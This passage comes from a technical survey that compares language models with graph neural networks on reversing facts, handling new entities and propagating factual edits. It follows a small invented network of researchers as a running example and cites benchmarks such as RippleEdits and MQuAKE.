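The most direct remedy is to train the model on the missing direction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' ability to recall relations in reverse.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's answers to reversed questions without training it on reversed facts. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 100 invented couples, such as that Alice's husband is Bob. They also added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which relate "wife" to "husband" without mentioning Bob. The model then named Bob's wife correctly about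 half the time, compared with almost never when it was trained only on the original facts. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the names were one-token numbers but about 10 percent with three-token names. Adding the simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" instead did not help.

Another method hides words in the training text and has the model fill them in, so it sometimes has to predict the name that comes first from the rest of the sentence. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on invented celebrities. BERT, an older model designed for such training, reversed 86.4 percent of the facts and Gemma 3 reversed 45.0 percent, while ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that comes first.

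They then compared the models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse. The vectors were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The models had probably stored the fact twice, once for each direction. GNN designers do something similar when they add inverse edges, but their procedure covers every edge automatically.

For facts common on the web, the gap has become much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the order of the text and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason first reduced the gap from nine points to two. The web may state many of these facts in both orders, so this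 is an easier test than one with invented facts.

Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But a model could also answer by checking each option against the forward fact. If the options for Ben's supervisor include Chen, "Chen supervised Ben" is enough to pick him. A link predictor also scores candidates it is given, so open questions put language models at a disadvantage that GNNs don't face.

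Reasoning models seem to use this kind of check. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts and then trained it to reason about them. When the only way to answer was to reverse a fact, the model recalled one name after another and compared each person's description with the one in the question. This worked better than answering immediately, but much less well than having all the facts in the prompt. The model has to recall the right name before it can check it, while a graph with inverse edges links the description directly to the name.

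Most of the difference therefore comes from where a fact is stored and what data the model was trained on. A transformer can often reverse a fact given in its prompt but not one stored only in its weights, and training on both directions of a relation narrows this gap.

### A researcher who joins later

Suppose a sixth researcher, Fay, joins the network after training. Ana supervises her, and she has written one paper with Dara. TransE scores a triple by how nearly h + r equals t, where h, r and t are the learned vectors for the head entity, relation and tail entity. It has no vector for Fay, and a random one would give random predictions. Even a fixed formula such as Adamic-Adar does better. Fay shares the co-author Dara with Ana, Chen and Eli, and Dara has four co-authors, so Fay's pairing with each of the three scores 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.72.

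GraIL, a GNN introduced by Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2020) in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, avoids the problem by learning nothing about particular entities. Like SEAL, it labels the nodes around a candidate pair by their distances to the two ends and scores the whole subgraph. Suppose it has to predict whether Ben is Fay's academic grandparent. If the subgraph is limited to nodes within one hop of both Ben and Fay, it contains only those two and Ana. Ana gets the label (1, 1), Fay (0, 1) and Ben (1, 0). Any other student, supervisor and supervisor's supervisor would have the same labels and relations, so what GraIL learned from them applies to Fay.

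Teru and colleagues prove that GraIL can represent any rule that follows a path of relations, even with a single number per node. They tested it on 12 graphs whose entities were all absent from training, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks true triples above false ones. GraIL had the best score on every graph, but its lead over programs that search for explicit rules varied. On one version of FB15K-237, it scored 84.7 percent and the best of these programs scored 75.2. On another, the scores were 91.7 and 91.2.

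GraIL still learns weights for each relation, so it can't use a relation that was missing from its training data. ULTRA, introduced in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), removes this limit as well. *LLM as Prompter* (2024) describes how it works. ULTRA first builds a second graph whose nodes are relations. Two relations can connect in four ways: head to head, tail to tail, head to tail or tail to head. Chen is the tail of "has supervisor" and the head of "works in", so those relations have a tail-to-head link. One GNN computes a vector for each relation from these links, starting from the relation in the question, and a second GNN like NBFNet uses the vectors to score entities. ULTRA can therefore compute a vector for R17 from its links to other relations.

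Zhu describes tests on 57 graphs, including 23 with both new entities and new relations. The table shows four graphs that ULTRA was not trained on, while the best earlier models were trained on data from the same source. The figures are the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten.

| Graph | Best earlier model, 50 false candidates | ULTRA, 50 false candidates | ULTRA, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
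| HM 1k | 62.5% | 79.6% | 9.2% |
| HM 3k | 37.5% | 71.7% | 7.7% |
| HM 5k | 39.9% | 69.4% | 7.1% |
| IndigoBM | 78.8% | 99.5% | 64.8% |

ULTRA transfers well enough to beat models trained for the task, but on the first three graphs it rarely ranks the right answer near the top of the full list. With 50 false candidates, random ranking would succeed about 20 percent of the time.

A transformer can handle new entities in the same way. In *Replacing Paths with Connection-Biased Attention for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Dutta, Gittens and colleagues (2025) give a transformer the triples around a candidate pair of entities. They replace each entity's name with one of three roles (head, tail or other) and adjust the attention between two triples according to which entities they share. They report that the transformer does better than GNNs that don't use paths and is competitive with those that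 do.

Language models can also use a new entity's name and description. If a prompt says that Fay studies river floods, the model can connect her with Chen, who works on the same subject, even if no training text mentions her. In the KG-LLM tests, which used entities missing from the training graph, a tuned Gemma with names and a path in its prompt did far better than TransE. The view based on facts about nodes predicts the best results in this case, since Fay's profile needs no stored edges.

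On the other three views, the weights alone should help little with Fay, because she has no paths in the training data, no position in the map and no stored fact to look up. Her edges have to be in the prompt, and the model may then be able to use rules and facts it already has. The small language models with one token per entity can't handle a new name without more training. Separate vectors helped Wang and Sun's transformers reverse facts, but a new person would not have these vectors.

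The difference on new entities therefore depends on whether the model stores something for each node. Some GNNs do, and some transformers don't.

### Chen moves to Oslo

If Chen's job moves from Delft to Oslo, replacing one edge in the graph is enough to update the results of both a lookup and NBFNet. If NBFNet had learned that people usually live where they work, it would then predict that Chen lives in Oslo. That learned pattern could also be out of date, for example if remote work had become common since training, and changing Chen's edge would not correct it. TransE would need retraining even for Chen's move, because it stores Chen's connection to Delft in its vectors.

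Researchers have developed methods to change a single fact in a language model's weights. They test these methods by asking the model questions whose answers should change as a result. RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark, has six kinds of question, four of which test whether a change spreads. *SUIT*, a paper on an editing method of the same name, reports results for 100 edits about well-known entities. The examples in the table apply the benchmark's categories to Chen's move.

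| Example after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Chen work? (using another name for Chen) | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| In which country does Chen work? | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Who works in Oslo? | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Where does Ben's supervisor work? | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and fourth questions both take two hops, but the edited fact comes first in one and second in the other. *SUIT* (2025) does not explain why the results differ, but the difference resembles the results for isolated facts in small transformers, which could use such a fact as a first step but not as a second. If a model keeps one copy of a fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, an edit may change only the lower copy. The model would then still answer "Delft" to the question about Ben's supervisor. With only 100 edits, there may have been few questions of this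 kind, so the exact zeros are somewhat uncertain.

The zeros are also striking because the right answer is the new object, which the edit has made more probable. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9 percent of the RippleEdits test questions about consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact. A model could get some of these right by repeating words from that fact, so the other scores may be too high.

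MQuAKE, another benchmark, consists of two- to four-hop questions whose answers change when one or more facts are edited. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) used it to test a method called JNO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. When JNO edits a fact, it takes account of related facts, including other changed facts in the same chain. Its average score was 9.4 percent higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier method's, and the advantage grew from 6.3 percent on two-hop questions to 15.8 percent on four-hop questions.

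However, this version of the test only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gave Oslo a probability of 2 percent, Delft 1 percent and Paris 60 percent would pass. The improvement shows that edits can spread further along a chain, but it doesn't measure how often the model would answer "Oslo".

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that editing a fact in one direction can also leave the reverse unchanged, and proposes making the edit in both directions. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) treats reversal and chaining failures as one problem, in which models learn facts without learning what follows from them.

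Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for a common cause. They changed who a woman's husband was in their artificial families and checked whether the model also changed its answers about the new husband's wife and the children's father. Models almost always learned the edit itself, whether or not they could reverse facts, but only those that could reverse facts also changed the related answers reliably. Across the models, the fit of the matrix formula accounted for 94 percent of the variation in how well edits spread. Nobody has yet shown that large pretrained models have the same structure.

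These results are evidence against the idea that pretrained models add up paths afresh for each question, because if they did, changing an edge should affect every path that uses it. The idea could still be right if the editing methods change only one of several copies of the edge. A map would also go out of date, since Ben's position could still reflect where Chen used to work. A model that relies on facts about nodes would respond immediately to a new profile in its prompt, but without one it would use what it had learned about Chen before the move.

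Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids changing the weights. In experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, Gemini did well at joining and reversing facts when all of them were in its prompt. After training to reason, it could join facts about equally well without having them in the prompt, but it was still much worse at reversing them. Those facts were new and contradicted nothing the model had learned, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about changed facts. With Chen's move, the model would have "Oslo" in its prompt and "Delft" in its weights, and it would have to answer with "Oslo". The prompt would also have to include the move every time someone asked about Ben's supervisor, even though the question never mentions Chen.
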